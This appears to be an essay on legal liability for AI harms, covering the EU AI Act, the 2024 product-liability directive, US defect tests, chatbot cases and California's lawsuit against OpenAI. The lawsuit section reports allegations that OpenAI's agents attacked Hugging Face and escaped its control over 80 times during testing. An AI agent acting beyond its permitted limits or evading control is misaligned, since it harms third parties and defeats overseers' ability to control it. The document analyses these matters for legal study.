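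In their 2021 paper *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that private standards bodies would make value judgments about people's rights, with little democratic control or participation by the groups affected. Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit have since argued that the Act combines two kinds of law that work differently. Product law sets an acceptable level of danger in advance for a whole class of goods, whereas courts protect fundamental rights by weighing the interests in a particular case. Jacobs and colleagues add that a procedure designed to find faults in physical production may not detect that a system is growing more biased as it learns from skewed feedback.

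Defenders of the Act can reply that it adds to the law on rights rather than replacing it. A rejected applicant can still sue the employer for discrimination. Applicants rarely know why they were rejected, so the logs and documentation that the Act requires could provide evidence that would not otherwise exist. Public bodies that enforce equality law can obtain the documentation through the market surveillance authority. This is a good reply to the claim that the Act is useless for protecting rights, but it doesn't answer Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius's objection to who sets the standards. An employer could also still mistake the CE marking for proof that a tool is fair.

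### What counts as a defective product

A CE marking does not protect a company from a product liability claim by someone its product has injured, as Jacobs and colleagues point out. American courts generally recognize three kinds of defect:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, such as a missing earth wire, however careful the maker was.
- A design defect makes every unit unreasonably dangerous.
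- A warning defect is a failure to give adequate instructions or warnings about a foreseeable danger.

Courts use two main tests for design defects. A design fails the consumer-expectation test if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. It fails the risk-utility test if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger at an acceptable cost. States differ in which test they use, and California uses both.

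Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to clean a stained bath, and it recommends mixing bleach with a cleaner that contains ammonia. The mixture gives off a poisonous gas, and the user spends a week in hospital.

A manufacturing defect would be hard to prove, because a learned system has no design drawing to depart from. The user's lawyer might argue that the answer broke the developer's published rules, but the developer would call those rules a goal rather than a design.

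The consumer-expectation test suits the user better, since users don't expect a cleaning tip to poison them. The developer could reply that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes. That reply would be stronger if the mistake were about a rare drug interaction, because ordinary users have no clear idea how reliable a chatbot should be on that subject.

For the risk-utility test, the lawyer might propose a filter that checks all answers about household chemicals. Suppose that each year it would cost $1 million and prevent 30 poisonings, each causing $100,000 of harm. Leaving it out would look unreasonable, because it would prevent $3 million of harm. But if the filter also blocked a million useful answers worth $3 each, its total cost would be $4 million, and the developer would have the better argument. Neither side would have to explain which parameters produced the bad answer.

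One of the bans in the EU's AI Act uses a similar idea. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. If a system has another purpose, the ban applies only when such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

A line under the chat window saying that the chatbot can make mistakes is probably too vague to be an adequate warning about poisonous gas. A developer that foresaw this danger well enough to warn about it specifically could probably have prevented the answer, and many American courts do not accept a warning in place of a reasonable safer design.

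### The EU's new liability rules

The EU's product-liability rules date from 1985 and were updated in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The new version, Directive 2024/2853, expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that companies put on the market after that date. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally can't use the directive against a private company and has to rely on existing national law.

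Someone who sues under these rules has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, courts may consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale. A company remains liable for defects introduced by software updates under its control.

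In any country, the poisoned user would need evidence that the company holds. The directive helps with this too. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence and presume a defect if the company doesn't comply. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, once the claimant shows that this is likely. The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the damage. The AI Act's requirements could therefore matter in court even if no regulator checks the product.

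The rules cover death, injury, and damage to private property and data. They don't cover discrimination, so the rejected job applicant can't claim under them. They also exclude purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) cites JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses from an AI agent. A company that sold an agent under its own brand would be liable under these rules if the agent injured someone, but not if it only lost their money.

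The Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who sue over negligent uses of AI, but withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) talks with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left, including how to divide responsibility among the companies that build and supply an AI system. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Parliament is split over reviving such rules. A Green member argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The comparison is fair, but the new directive already covers physical injuries caused by AI. The stronger case for reviving the second law concerns other kinds of harm, such as discrimination.

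### Whether a chatbot is a product in American law

American courts have often refused to treat information as a product. Two mushroom hunters needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. In 1991 a federal appeals court held that they could not sue the publisher under product liability law, because that law covers physical things and not the ideas in a book. An AI developer can argue that a chatbot's answer is much like a sentence in the encyclopedia.

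The leading case on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on the app Character.AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its chatbots expressed. This was an early ruling by one trial court, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective. Other families have made similar claims. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in California for defective design, failure to warn and negligence.

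The Florida judge's distinction works well for age checks but less well for the advice about bleach. The user's lawyer would accurately say that the design lacked a filter, and the developer would also be accurate in saying that the complaint was about the content of a sentence.

The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products. Injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government could sue developers for defective design or inadequate warnings, and developers could not use their terms of service to escape liability. Courts would still have to decide which designs are reasonable.

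### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of making deceptive claims about safety and putting the public at risk. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* bases the suit on two state laws rather than on product liability: the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code that lets public officials act against a public nuisance.

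The Attorney General's complaint alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and misled the public about how closely it monitored them. It also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state still has to prove these allegations.

Product liability would have been an awkward basis for the suit, because it generally applies to companies that sell or distribute a product, and OpenAI never meant to release the main model involved. Nuisance law deals with activities that harm the public, such as a factory filling a neighbourhood with fumes, whether or not the factory has sold anything. Courts disagree about whether it also covers products. In 2017 a California appeals court held that companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes had to pay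 towards removing it, but in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court rejected a similar claim against a maker of opioids. OpenAI's case is closer to the factory example, since the harm came from its own testing.

The remedies also differ. In a product liability case, the injured person usually wants money, but California is also asking for court orders, which could change how OpenAI tests its next model.

### What lawsuits can and can't do

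Courts can judge an AI system's behavior without a specification written in advance. For example, a jury can decide that a chatbot should not have recommended a poisonous mixture for cleaning a bath, even if no rule covered such advice. Lawsuits can also force companies to hand over internal documents, and rulings would gradually show developers what courts consider reasonable care.

However, a victim has to know whom to sue. A job applicant may never suspect that a biased tool rejected them. Someone who loses their savings to a phishing email can't tell whether a model wrote it, or which one.

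Liability also gives companies too little reason to prevent harm that they could never pay for. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing a $2 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is

1% × $2 trillion = $20 billion

But the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only

1% × $100 billion = $1 billion

If the company could remove the risk for $5 billion, society would gain $15 billion, but its shareholders would lose $4 billion. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the amount insurers were willing to cover.

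The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way around this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. The company would then pay for that risk while it still had the money. The attack on Hugging Face might be such a case, but a court would have to estimate how likely it was to become a catastrophe, and nobody yet has a reliable way to do so.
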